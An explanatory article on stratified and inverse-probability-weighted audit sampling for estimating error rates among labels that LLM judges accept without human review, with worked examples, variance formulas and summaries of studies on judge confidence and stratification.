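# Stratified and confidence-weighted audit sampling of automatically accepted labels

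## Labels accepted without review, and why they are audited

Audit sampling of automatically accepted labels is a statistical method for estimating how many of the labels accepted without human review are wrong. A label is a verdict on an item, such as that a video breaks the rules, a sentence is accurate, or answer A is better than answer B. Companies and researchers now leave much of this work to a judge, which is an automated system (usually a large language model) that assigns or checks labels. They tend to keep the judge's confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to people. In an audit, an expert checks a kept label chosen by a known random procedure. A sample of audits gives an estimate of the error rate among all the kept labels, including the great majority that no expert sees. Expert time is scarce, so most of the theory concerns how to allocate it.

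### How labels enter a dataset unreviewed

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind at TikTok. A model estimates the probability that a video breaks a given rule, such as the one against clickbait. The system records a violation if the probability is above an upper threshold and no violation if it is below a lower one, and these labels enter the dataset without human review. Human annotators label the videos in between. The team defined the saving as the largest share of videos the model could label without overall quality falling below that of fully manual labelling. This saving ranged from 27% to 85% of human labour across three kinds of content. TikTok then uses the labels to train the smaller models that moderate the platform and to measure how common each kind of violation is.

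An accepted label enters the dataset on the judge's decision, without review. This matters for AI safety because the labeled items are often the outputs of other AI systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists dividing items between AI and human raters as one way to oversee such systems, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on fact-checking. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Its rating was used when its confidence exceeded 0.62; otherwise, people rated the sentence. The combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI rater alone.

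Confidence means the judge's score for how likely its label is to be right, whether or not that score is accurate. Some judges output a probability for every possible label. Jain and colleagues ran their rater 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority as the confidence score. Many pipelines ask a language model to state a number. Confidence is calibrated when labels scored at 90% are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other score. Current models often fall well short of that. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked eight models for their confidence on MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, and found that all eight were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 points, and the widest gap was almost 60 points.

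### Errors above the threshold

An audit estimates the share of accepted labels that are errors, meaning labels an expert would reject.

A confidence threshold does not control the share of accepted labels that are wrong. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) tested a simple rule on three text datasets: accept the model's label when its stated chance of error is below 10%, and use an expert label otherwise. On headlines about global warming, the rule accepted 62.5% of the labels and left 10.1% of the whole dataset wrong. Expert labels count as correct, so all the errors were in the accepted labels, about 16% of which were wrong. The same calculation gives roughly 17% for a dataset on media bias and 14% for one on misinformation. The labels came from GPT-4o, an older model, and newer ones may well do better on these tasks.

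Language models still give wrong answers with high confidence. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of legal questions, GPT-6 Luna had to pick the correct holding of a court case from a list, or abstain if the list did not contain it. When no option was correct, it picked one anyway 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 0.91.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns label probabilities and no text, as a first judge whose uncertain verdicts go to a stronger one. Jev's confidence was informative. It was right on 94.7% of items when its confidence was at least 0.9 and on 67.7% of the rest. But on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers, labels with confidence of 0.9 or more still made up 21% of Jev's errors, and the share was larger for the more expensive judges, at 41% for GPT-6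 Astra and 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A confidently wrong label is an accepted label that is wrong even though the judge gave it high confidence. These labels are hard to catch when cleaning a dataset because the natural procedure is to recheck the least confident labels first, which leaves these until last.

### Verification bias

People check the items below the threshold, but their findings give a biased estimate of the judge's overall reliability. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and it arises whenever a test result influences who gets the definitive examination. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction for it in 1983.

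Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients who have a scan, 100 have abnormal results. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if 5 in 40 patients with normal scans have cancer, there are about 50 cancers among all 400. Similarly, 50 in 75 implies about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

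In the labelling pipeline, the judge plays the role of the scan and human review plays the role of the biopsy. The problem is more severe here because, without audits, none of the accepted labels are reviewed. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the Begg–Greenes correction scales up from the verified patients within each test result, so it cannot work for a group that has none. With only a few verified cases, the estimate is imprecise. If the 40 biopsies in the example had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected figure would have been 87% instead of 77%.

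In the fact-checking data of Jain and colleagues, the ratings sent for human review were a poor guide to errors among the accepted ones. The researchers used a threshold to send 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. The AI rater was right on only 60.5% of those 280, which makes about 111 errors. Its 87.7% accuracy on the full set implies about 236 errors in all, so about 125 were among the 1,638 accepted ratings, an error rate of about 7.6%. Counting only the errors in the reviewed part would miss more than half of the total, and applying its 39.5% error rate to the accepted ratings would overstate their error rate about fivefold. The researchers could calculate this only because they had reference labels for all 1,918 sentences, which a working pipeline does not have.

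If confidence alone decides which items people review, the error rate they find at a given confidence is a fair estimate for that confidence. But they review only items below the threshold, so extending the curve of error rate against confidence to the accepted labels above it means assuming that the judge's errors follow the same trend there. This assumption can fail. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that Jev's errors became rarer as confidence rose on six of seven sets of graded ratings, but on the seventh, essays by learners of English, the error rate was flat. Confident errors can also have different causes from less confident ones. Li and colleagues tested Jev on pairs of answers that differed in how elaborate their style was. At high confidence, its error rate was 7.9% when the worse answer was the more elaborate one and 1.5% when the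 better answer was.

Agreement from a second automated judge is weak evidence that a confident label is correct, because models often make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch checked how three other language models judged the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors on those sets. The other models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. Some of these "errors" are debatable, since the human raters disagreed on most of the items that several people rated. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at TikTok, where a second or third model often repeated the first one's label.

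The remaining option is human auditors, and they need to be accurate. The ordinary raters in the fact-checking study were right 75.1% of the time, well below the AI rater whose work they would have been auditing. When label errors are rare, even a few auditing mistakes can distort the measured error rate. If 2% of labels are wrong and the auditor catches all of them but also rejects 1% of the correct ones, the measured rate is about 3%. Choi and colleagues treat the expert's verdict as final in their basic formulas, then extend them to imperfect human checks.

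### A pool of 100,000 accepted labels

An invented pool will make the arithmetic concrete. A judge has labelled a large collection, people have dealt with everything below the confidence threshold, and 100,000 accepted labels remain. They fall into three groups:

| Judge's confidence | Accepted labels | Share wrong | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80,000 | 0.5% | 400 |
| Middle | 15,000 | 4% | 600 |
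| Low, just above the threshold | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 2.0% | 2,000 |

The owner of the dataset knows the sizes of the groups, because the judge's scores are on file. An audit has to find out the values in the two right-hand columns, and the budget allows 1,000 audits. The 400 errors in the top row are the confidently wrong labels. They make up a fifth of all errors but are spread over four fifths of the pool, so an expert who looked only there would check an average of 200 labels for every error found, compared with five in the bottom row.

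### The simple random audit

The simplest design gives every accepted label the same chance of being audited, here 1 in 100. The estimated error rate is then the share of audited labels that the expert rejects. TikTok's quality checks work in roughly this way, since staff sample accepted labels at the same rate as human labels.

The audit's estimate of the pool's error rate depends on random selection. Suppose the expert rejects 20 of the 1,000 labels. By themselves, these verdicts prove only that the pool contains at least 20 errors and at least 980 correct labels, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 0.02% and 99.02%. Choi and colleagues derive bounds of this kind to separate what the revealed labels establish from what the sampling design adds. Because the labels were chosen at random, the sample is unlikely to differ greatly from the pool, and one can calculate the probability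 that it does.

The usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that comes from sampling alone. Write *p* for the true error rate and *n* for the number of audits. Score each audited label 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A single score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average of *n* independent scores has that variance divided by *n*. The standard error is the square root:

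√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points.

Drawing without replacement makes the true figure about 0.5% smaller in relative terms, which is negligible in a pool this large. An estimate from this audit will typically fall between about 1.6% and 2.4%, which is precise enough for many purposes. The number of audits needed grows with the square of the precision, so halving the standard error to 0.22 points takes 4,000 audits, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes 19,600.

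The design does much worse on the confidently wrong labels. On average, 800 of the 1,000 audits fall in the high-confidence group and find 4 errors, while the 150 and 50 audits in the other two groups find 6 and 10. Four of the 400 confidently wrong labels is very little to learn from, and about one sample in eleven would contain only one or none. An estimate of the high-confidence group's error rate from its 800 or so audits would have a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, against a true rate of 0.5%.

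Suppose the judge gets worse in this group, perhaps after an update, and its error rate doubles to 1%. The pool gains 400 errors, and the overall rate rises from 2.0% to 2.4%. That increase is smaller than one standard error, so the overall estimate from a simple random audit probably wouldn't reveal it. Drawing more of the audits from the high-confidence group would reveal the change sooner. However, the share of rejected labels would then underestimate the pool's error rate unless each audited label was weighted to account for its chance of being drawn.

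## Weighting audited labels by their chance of selection

An audit can concentrate on one part of the pool and still give a fair estimate for the whole if each audited label is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) gives a general technique from survey statistics for samples whose units have unequal chances of selection, and the technique applies to labels almost unchanged. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) uses this technique to estimate the accuracy of image classifiers from a small number of human labels.

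### The Horvitz–Thompson estimate

The inclusion probability of label *i*, written π*ᵢ*, is the chance that the label enters the audit sample. The design fixes it before the draw. In the simple random audit, it is 1/100 for every label. In other designs, it varies between labels and can depend on anything the owner knows about a label beforehand, such as the judge's confidence, the assigned label or the task type.

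Let *yᵢ* be 1 if the expert would reject label *i* and 0 otherwise. The error rate of a pool of *N* labels is *p* = (1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*, summed over the whole pool. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate sums over the audited labels only and divides each score by its inclusion probability:

p̂ = (1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*/π*ᵢ* (audited labels).

The factor 1/π*ᵢ* is the label's weight. Strief and Meeden describe it in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* as the number of population units that the sampled unit represents. A label with a 1 in 200 chance of selection represents itself and 199 others.

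The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* gives a short proof that the estimate is unbiased. Let δ*ᵢ* be 1 if label *i* enters the sample and 0 if it does not. The sum can then run over the whole pool, because the unaudited labels contribute nothing:

p̂ = (1/*N*) Σ δ*ᵢyᵢ*/π*ᵢ* (all labels).

Only the δ*ᵢ* are random, and the expected value of δ*ᵢ* is π*ᵢ*. The inclusion probabilities therefore cancel:

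E(p̂) = (1/*N*) Σ π*ᵢyᵢ*/π*ᵢ* = (1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ* = *p*.

The cancellation works only if every π*ᵢ* is above zero. The proof doesn't use the judge's confidence. Each label in the pool is already right or wrong, and only the draw is random, so the result would hold even for a judge that was more confident when it was wrong. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proved a similar result for social-science regressions on labels from language models. Their estimates remain valid in large samples however biased the automated labels are, as long as researchers know each document's chance of expert labelling and that chance is never zero.

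Methods that don't use a random audit of the pool need stronger assumptions. One common method measures a judge's error rates once, on a reference set, and uses them to correct its verdicts everywhere. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) tested this method on a partly simulated benchmark of four AI agents, whose judge made more mistakes on some kinds of run than on others. The corrected success rates had average errors of up to 24.5 percentage points, and the correction did not rank the four agents correctly in any of 250 repetitions. Estimates that combined a prediction with weighted random audits had an average error below 0.3 percentage points for every agent.

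### From single labels to strata

Most audits set inclusion probabilities by group. The owner divides the accepted labels into strata, which are non-overlapping groups, and draws a simple random sample from each. If stratum *h* has *Nₕ* labels and gets *nₕ* audits, each of its labels has inclusion probability *nₕ*/*Nₕ* and weight *Nₕ*/*nₕ*. Write *xₕ* for the number of errors the expert finds there. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate becomes

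p̂ = (1/*N*) Σ (*Nₕ*/*nₕ*) *xₕ* = Σ (*Nₕ*/*N*)(*xₕ*/*nₕ*),

which is the average of the error rates found in the strata, weighted by stratum size. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, define their stratified estimate of a classifier's accuracy in this form.

Suppose the owner of the example pool assigns 400 audits to the high-confidence group and 300 to each of the others. On average, the expert finds:

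| Judge's confidence | Accepted labels | Audits | Weight | Errors found | Errors × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80,000 | 400 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Middle | 15,000 | 300 | 50 | 12 | 600 |
| Low | 5,000 | 300 | 16.7 | 60 | 1,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | | 74 | 2,000 |

Dividing 74 errors by 1,000 audits gives an error rate of 7.4%, almost four times the true figure. The low-confidence group causes most of the excess, since it received 30% of the audits and holds 5% of the labels. The weights turn the same 74 errors into 2,000, or 2.0% of the pool. (Whether 400, 300 and 300 is a good split depends on how much the errors vary within each stratum.)

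Choi and colleagues checked the stratified estimate by simulation. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions, by the model's stated confidence and ran 5,000 simulated audits for each combination of budget and allocation across the groups. The model's true accuracy was 80.54%. The estimates showed almost no bias at any of the five budgets, under any of the allocations.

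The weights come from the sampling design, so the design has to be recorded. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, recommend storing the selection probabilities with the labels. An owner who kept the 1,000 verdicts above but not the group each came from could compute only the 7.4%. Estimating the probabilities from data afterwards is second best because, as *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) points out, estimated probabilities do not in general keep the estimate exactly unbiased.

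### A stratum with no audits

Now suppose the owner considers the high-confidence labels safe and audits none of them. Even if the expert checks all 20,000 other labels without making a mistake and finds 1,600 errors, the 80,000 unaudited labels could contain anywhere from 0 to 80,000 more. The pool's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.6% to 81.6%.

Choi and colleagues give the general bounds. They write them for accuracy, but the form is the same for errors. Let *Wₕ* = *Nₕ*/*N* be the stratum's share of the pool, *fₕ* the fraction of its labels that the expert audited, and *eₕ* the error rate among those. Then

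Σ *Wₕfₕeₕ* ≤ *p* ≤ Σ *Wₕ*(*fₕeₕ* + 1 − *fₕ*).

The lower bound counts every unaudited label as correct and the upper bound counts every one as wrong, so the gap between them equals the unaudited share of the pool. For the audit of 400, 300 and 300 labels, the bounds are 0.074% and 99.074%, the same width as for the simple random audit. Random selection again makes most of that range very improbable for the strata it covers, but the full range remains for any stratum with no draws.

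Filling the gap with a guess can give a wrong estimate. Counting the unaudited stratum as free of errors gives 1.6%, and applying the error rate of the audited strata to it gives 8%. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a fifth of an agent's runs had no reference labels. The agent's true success rate was 52.5%, and the available data were consistent with any rate from 44.5% to 64.5%. Extrapolating from the short runs gave 43.1%, which is below that range.

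Outside knowledge can narrow the bounds. If the owner assumes that high-confidence labels are wrong no more often than middle-confidence ones, the upper bound falls from 81.6% to 4.8%. This result depends on the judge's confidence being informative near the top of its range. Randomly auditing high-confidence labels would make the assumption unnecessary.

### Random draws and suspicious items

Having an expert check the accepted labels that seem wrong is a sensible way to find errors, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many there are. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard from the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, separates audit sampling from the selection of specific items, such as suspicious or unusual ones. It states that results from selected items "cannot be projected to the entire population".

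Suppose an expert skims the high-confidence group in the example pool, picks 400 odd-looking labels and finds that 40 are wrong. Giving each wrong label the weight of 200 would imply 8,000 errors in the group, twenty times the real number. No other weight would correct the estimate, because nobody knows the chance that the expert would pick a given label, and for an error that looks plausible that chance may have been zero.

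The expert's picks can still contribute if they form their own stratum, with inclusion probability 1 and weight 1. Their 40 errors then count as 40. A random sample of 400 from the other 79,600 labels, each with weight 199, estimates the remaining 360 errors.

A random draw can also favour suspicious items, as long as every other item has some chance of being selected. Chew and Williams consider datasets where two people label each audited item and a more senior expert settles some of the cases. They recommend sending the expert a larger share of the disagreements, but also a random share of the agreements, because the audit would otherwise miss errors in items that only look easy. Similarly, auditing every label with confidence below 0.95 and none above it gives no estimate for the whole pool, but adding a random 1 in 200 of the labels above 0.95 makes an estimate possible. The recorded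 weights will be wrong if an expert swaps a difficult label for an easier one, because the swap changes both labels' chances of selection.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

A common variant, named after the statistician Jaroslav Hájek, replaces the pool size *N* with the sum of the weights in the sample:

p̂ = (Σ *yᵢ*/π*ᵢ*) / (Σ 1/π*ᵢ*) (audited labels).

The denominator, the sum of the weights, estimates *N*. With a fixed number of audits in each stratum it equals *N* exactly (400 × 200 + 300 × 50 + 300 × 16.7 = 100,000), so the two versions agree. They differ when the number of audits is random, as when a pipeline selects each label independently as it arrives, with probability 1/200, 1/50 or 3/50 for high-, middle- and low-confidence labels respectively. The expected numbers of audits are again 400, 300 and 300, but the actual numbers vary, and the sum of the weights typically misses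 100,000 by about 4,100.

The choice between the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators hardly matters for the error rate, where their standard errors are 0.35 and 0.36 percentage points. If the owner instead estimates accuracy, scoring each correct label 1, the Horvitz–Thompson standard error rises to 4.1 points, while Hájek's stays at 0.36. Nearly every audited label then adds its weight to the total, so a few extra audits in the high-confidence group raise the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, sometimes above 100%. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights, which cancels most of this effect.

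*Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2025), a software guide, lists three situations, taken from a standard textbook, in which the Hájek estimator is usually better: when the scores are all close to their average, when the sample size varies, or when the chance of selection is weakly or negatively correlated with the scores. All three hold for estimating accuracy in this pool, where 98% of the scores are 1 and the labels with the highest chance of selection are the least often correct. Horvitz–Thompson is favoured for estimating errors, because they are most common where the chance of selection is highest.

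Hájek's version is slightly biased because it divides one random quantity by another. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) uses it for audits with unequal selection probabilities and describes accepting this bias as a trade for lower variance. Hájek's version is also useful when the owner does not know *N*, or when some labels have very small inclusion probabilities and therefore very large weights.

### How far off an unbiased estimate can be

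Unbiasedness is a property of the average over all the samples that the design could have produced. The owner sees one of them.

If the expert who checked all 20,000 middle- and low-confidence labels also audits one random label from the high-confidence group, that label has a weight of 80,000. If it is correct, which has a probability of 99.5%, the estimated overall error rate is 1.6%. If it is wrong, the estimate is 81.6%. The average is 0.995 × 1.6% + 0.005 × 81.6% = 2.0%, which is the true error rate, so the estimate is unbiased, but it is useless for learning about the high-confidence labels.

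The audit of 400, 300 and 300 labels has a milder form of the same problem. Each error found in the high-confidence group adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall estimate. On average, a sample from this group contains two errors, but about 13% of samples contain none and about 5% contain five or more. With average results in the other groups, the overall estimate is 1.6% if the sample contains no errors and at least 2.6% if it contains five or more.

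The spread of the estimates also depends on which labels tend to be sampled together, and the individual inclusion probabilities do not determine this. Suppose the owner sorts the pool by date into 100 batches of 1,000 and audits one whole batch, chosen at random. Every label has a 1 in 100 chance of selection, just as in the simple random audit. But if a faulty update put all 2,000 errors into two of the batches, the estimated error rate would be 0% for 98 of the possible draws and 100% for the other two.

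### When the expert is wrong

The weights extend the expert's verdicts to the whole pool, including any systematic mistakes, and a larger sample does not correct them. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, calls this nonsampling risk and notes that an auditor who examines every item may still fail to recognize misstatements.

Choi and colleagues give a correction. Stated for errors, let *s* be the expert's sensitivity, meaning the chance of rejecting a label that is wrong, and let *a* be the false-positive rate, the chance of rejecting one that is right. The rate of rejections that the audit estimates is then

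*r* = *sp* + *a*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to *p* = (*r* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*).

An expert who catches 90% of wrong labels and rejects 1% of correct ones would reject 2.78% of the example pool, and the formula recovers the pool's error rate of (0.0278 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.02. The owner uses the weighted estimate from the audit in place of *r*. Dividing by 0.89 makes the standard error about 12% larger.

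The formula requires that *s* and *a* differ, and their values must come from another source, such as a set of labels that a panel has settled carefully. With only one fallible verdict per label and no information about the expert's reliability, the true error rate cannot be determined. Measuring *s* and *a* also adds uncertainty. If the panel's set contains 1,000 correct labels, uncertainty about *a* alone adds a standard error of 0.35 percentage points to the corrected rate. This is about as large as the sampling error of the whole audit, and further audits don't reduce it. Uncertainty about the sensitivity *s* matters much less when errors are rare. Measuring *s* on only 100 wrong labels would add about 0.07 points.

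The correction also assumes that *s* and *a* are the same in every stratum. Suppose the expert catches every error and wrongly rejects 1% of correct labels in the middle- and low-confidence groups, but only 0.2% in the high-confidence group, where the items are easier. The audit's rejection rate would be about 2.3%. Correcting it with *a* = 1% would give 1.4%, which is further from the true 2.0% than the uncorrected figure. Applied to the high-confidence group alone, the formula would give a negative error rate, which is a useful warning sign. Ameur and colleagues found the same failure with judges. An owner can avoid it by measuring the expert's error rates separately in each stratum, but this requires a larger panel set.

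Chew and Williams avoid the assumption by adding a second random draw. Ordinary annotators label the audit sample, then an expert reviews a randomly chosen part of it and makes the final decision. A label's weight is one over the product of its two chances of selection, so a label with a 1 in 10 chance of audit and a 1 in 4 chance of expert review has a weight of 40. The annotators' verdicts on the rest of the sample are still useful because they partly predict what the expert would have decided.

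The researchers simulated this by estimating what share of 50,000 items had a given property. In the scenario they considered realistic, treating the combined verdict of two annotators as the truth produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true share only 57% of the time. They attribute the failure of majority votes to hard items that mislead both annotators at once. Weighting only the expert's verdicts raised the figure to 94%. Their full method reached 95%, with a typical error about 12% smaller than with the expert's verdicts alone. It still treats the final expert's verdicts as the truth, so any bias in them passes into the estimate.

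## Dividing accepted labels into strata

As long as every stratum gets audits, the choice of strata affects only the precision of the weighted estimate, though the effect can be large. The main variables to stratify by are the judge's confidence, the label it assigned and the type of task.

### Variance between and within strata

The scores in the whole pool, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, have variance *p*(1 − *p*). If stratum *h* holds a share *Wₕ* of the labels and has error rate *pₕ*, this variance splits exactly into two parts:

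*p*(1 − *p*) = Σ *Wₕpₕ*(1 − *pₕ*) + Σ *Wₕ*(*pₕ* − *p*)².

The first sum is the average variance within the strata. The second is the variance between them, which is large when their error rates differ.

A simple random audit suffers from both. By bad luck it may draw too many low-confidence labels, which pushes the estimate up. Proportional allocation, which gives each stratum a share of the audits equal to its share of the labels, rules out this kind of luck. The error rate found in stratum *h* then has variance *pₕ*(1 − *pₕ*)/(*Wₕn*), and it enters the overall estimate with weight *Wₕ*. Squaring the weights and adding up gives

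(1/*n*) Σ *Wₕpₕ*(1 − *pₕ*),

so the variance between strata has dropped out. For the example pool, the two parts are:

| Judge's confidence | Share of pool | Share wrong | Within strata | Between strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.5% | 0.00398 | 0.00018 |
| Middle | 15% | 4% | 0.00576 | 0.00006 |
| Low | 5% | 20% | 0.00800 | 0.00162 |
| All | 100% | 2.0% | 0.01774 | 0.00186 |

The total variance is 0.0196, and 9.5% of it lies between the strata. With 800, 150 and 50 audits in the three strata, the standard error falls from 0.44 to 0.42 percentage points, so about 905 stratified audits are as precise as 1,000 simple random ones. The gain is modest because even in the worst stratum four labels in five are right, and no one can tell beforehand which ones.

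Most of the gain comes from the low-confidence group. If the owner finds a feature that splits this group into halves with error rates of 35% and 5%, the share of variance removed rises from 9.5% to about 15%. Splitting the high-confidence group into halves with error rates of 0.8% and 0.2% removes less than another 0.04%, although one half has four times the error rate of the other, because the formula uses squared differences in percentage points rather than ratios. A dividing line that helps to locate confidently wrong labels may therefore barely improve the precision of the overall estimate.

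Poorly chosen strata do little harm under proportional allocation. The between-strata sum cannot be negative, so the worst case is a gain of zero, apart from small losses from rounding the numbers of audits. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, simulated strata unrelated to a machine's scoring errors and found that stratified sampling performed about as well as simple random sampling.

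### Confidence as a ranking

The variance split contains error rates and stratum sizes but no confidence scores. Confidence can therefore give useful strata as long as it orders the labels in a way that is related to their error rates, even if it is not calibrated. An overconfident judge that scores every label between 0.95 and 0.99 can produce the same strata as a calibrated one if both rank the labels in the same order. A judge that made more errors as its confidence rose could also give useful strata. Confidence does not give useful strata when the error rate does not change with it, as was the case for Jev's ratings of learners' essays, or when the judge gives nearly every label the same score.

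Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much precision such a ranking adds. They took four datasets that people had already labelled in full, hid the human labels, and revealed only those that a sampling procedure selected. Three of the datasets record which of two responses people preferred: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). Two language models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3.8 27B, judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the models' probabilities of a win, tie or loss into a single score. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, contains the answers of 19 question-answering systems to the same 1,000 questions. Its human labels record whether the cited evidence supports the answer, and its scores come from an automatic checker called AutoAIS.

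In the main comparison, the procedure could obtain human labels for a quarter of the items. The researchers sorted the items by score, divided them into ten equal bins and sampled from each bin in proportion to its size. For datasets with natural groups, such as HelpSteer3's four task types, they made ten bins within each group. They compared the mean squared error (the average squared difference between an estimate and the true value) with that of a sample of the same size drawn without score bins.

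Leaving out the bins made the mean squared error 1.07 to 1.62 times as high on the preference datasets, and up to 2.96 times as high on AttributedQA. A ratio of 1.62 means the bins removed about 38% of the variance. The gains were smallest on Chatbot Arena and, among the preference datasets, largest on HelpSteer3, where the comparison sample already used the task types as strata. Qwen's scores gave a larger gain than Mistral's in every preference comparison. To confirm that the gains came from the order of the scores, the researchers shuffled the scores among the items 100 times. The ratios then averaged between 0.999 and 1.001.

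These ratios probably overstate what an audit of accepted labels would gain. Liu and colleagues estimated average human verdicts, such as the share of answers with good evidence, and any competent judge separates supported answers from unsupported ones. An audit's strata must separate the judge's mistakes from its correct verdicts, which is harder. On the same scale, the ratio for the example pool is 1.10.

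### Where to draw the lines

Equal bins are simple, but they are not always the best use of a ranking. Let *qᵢ* be the chance that label *i* is wrong, given everything the owner knows about it before the audit. The expected variance within a large stratum is then approximately

(average of *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)) + (variance of *qᵢ* within the stratum).

Averaged over the whole pool, the first part reflects the unpredictability of single labels and is the same however the owner divides the labels. The best strata make the second part as small as possible by grouping labels with similar chances of error. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, tries to solve the same problem by sorting values into a set number of groups so that the squared distances to the group averages are as small as possible. Fogliato and colleagues proved that, under proportional allocation, applying the k-means criterion to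 accurate predictions of correctness produces the strata that give the most precise estimate. An owner who has such predictions gains nothing by also clustering on the content of the items.

In the example pool, poorly placed boundaries make ten strata less effective than three. Ten equal confidence bins would put the high-confidence labels in the first eight bins, two thirds of the middle group in the ninth, and the rest of the middle group in the tenth with all the low-confidence labels. If error rates are uniform inside each original group, the tenth bin has an error rate of 12%. The ten bins remove 6.2% of the variance, while three well-placed strata remove 9.5%.

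Fogliato and colleagues tested k-means strata by estimating the accuracy of CLIP, a model that can classify images into categories described in words without training on the particular task. They used a broad benchmark of image tasks, always with ten strata. To predict which answers were correct, they used either the model's own confidence or the scores of a larger CLIP model. With the larger model's scores, stratifying under proportional allocation reduced mean squared error by up to about tenfold on some tasks and not at all on others. Strata based on predicted correctness generally beat strata based on the model's internal representation of the images, and the larger model's scores improved them further on every task.

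A tenfold reduction requires about 90% of the variance to lie between the strata, so the scores must have almost identified the individual wrong answers. Scores are unlikely to do this in a pool of accepted labels, because the pipeline has already sent the most doubtful items to people. DMLab Frames was at the other extreme. The predicted scores of its right and wrong answers mostly overlapped, and stratification gave no reduction.

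K-means uses the distances between scores as well as their order, so badly distorted confidence scores could in principle lead to poor stratum boundaries. In these experiments, calibrating the scores did not appear to change the strata, and precision under proportional allocation stayed the same.

### The assigned label

The judge's label can help separate errors from correct answers even if its confidence does not. Suppose 2% of videos break a rule, and the judge is right 99% of the time on both violating and innocent videos. Because innocent videos are much more common, a third of its "violation" labels will be wrong, compared with only 0.02% of its "no violation" labels. Using one stratum for each label would remove about 32% of the variance.

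*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of dividing line on judges that grade how relevant a document is to a search query. The judges were three fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 30B. The human grades came from TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020, which have four grades, and TREC Robust 2004, which has three. For each of the nine combinations of judge and collection, the researchers fitted regressions that predict whether the judge's grade matches the human one. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one.

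The assigned grade reached 0.21 to 0.62. The judge's probability for its chosen grade reached only 0.03 to 0.26 and was the weaker predictor in all nine combinations. Adding it to the grade raised the fit by at most 0.03.

The researchers then simulated audits that estimated the average distance between the judge's grade and the human grade. Their procedure drew one label at a time, with each stratum's chance proportional to its size, and stopped when the 95% margin of error fell to 0.05. With one stratum per grade, it needed 22% to 76% fewer human labels than simple random sampling. The largest reduction was 86%, from 824 labels to 115, for Qwen on Robust 2004 with six strata based on grade and probability.

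The 86% figure may be unreliable. Probability barely improved the prediction of Qwen's errors on this collection, yet adding it to the strata cut the number of labels needed from 257 to 115. A rule that stops sampling when the estimated margin is small enough can stop too early, because a stratum with only a few sampled labels may seem to have no variance. Merlo and colleagues don't report how often their intervals contained the true value. The savings from grade alone are easier to trust because they rest on fewer, larger strata.

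The ranking of the two features also may not fully hold for accepted labels. The collections contain all of the judges' verdicts, whereas a pipeline accepts only confident ones. This narrows the range of confidence, which may make confidence even less useful for distinguishing errors from correct labels. But it may also remove many of the errors that made the assigned grade informative.

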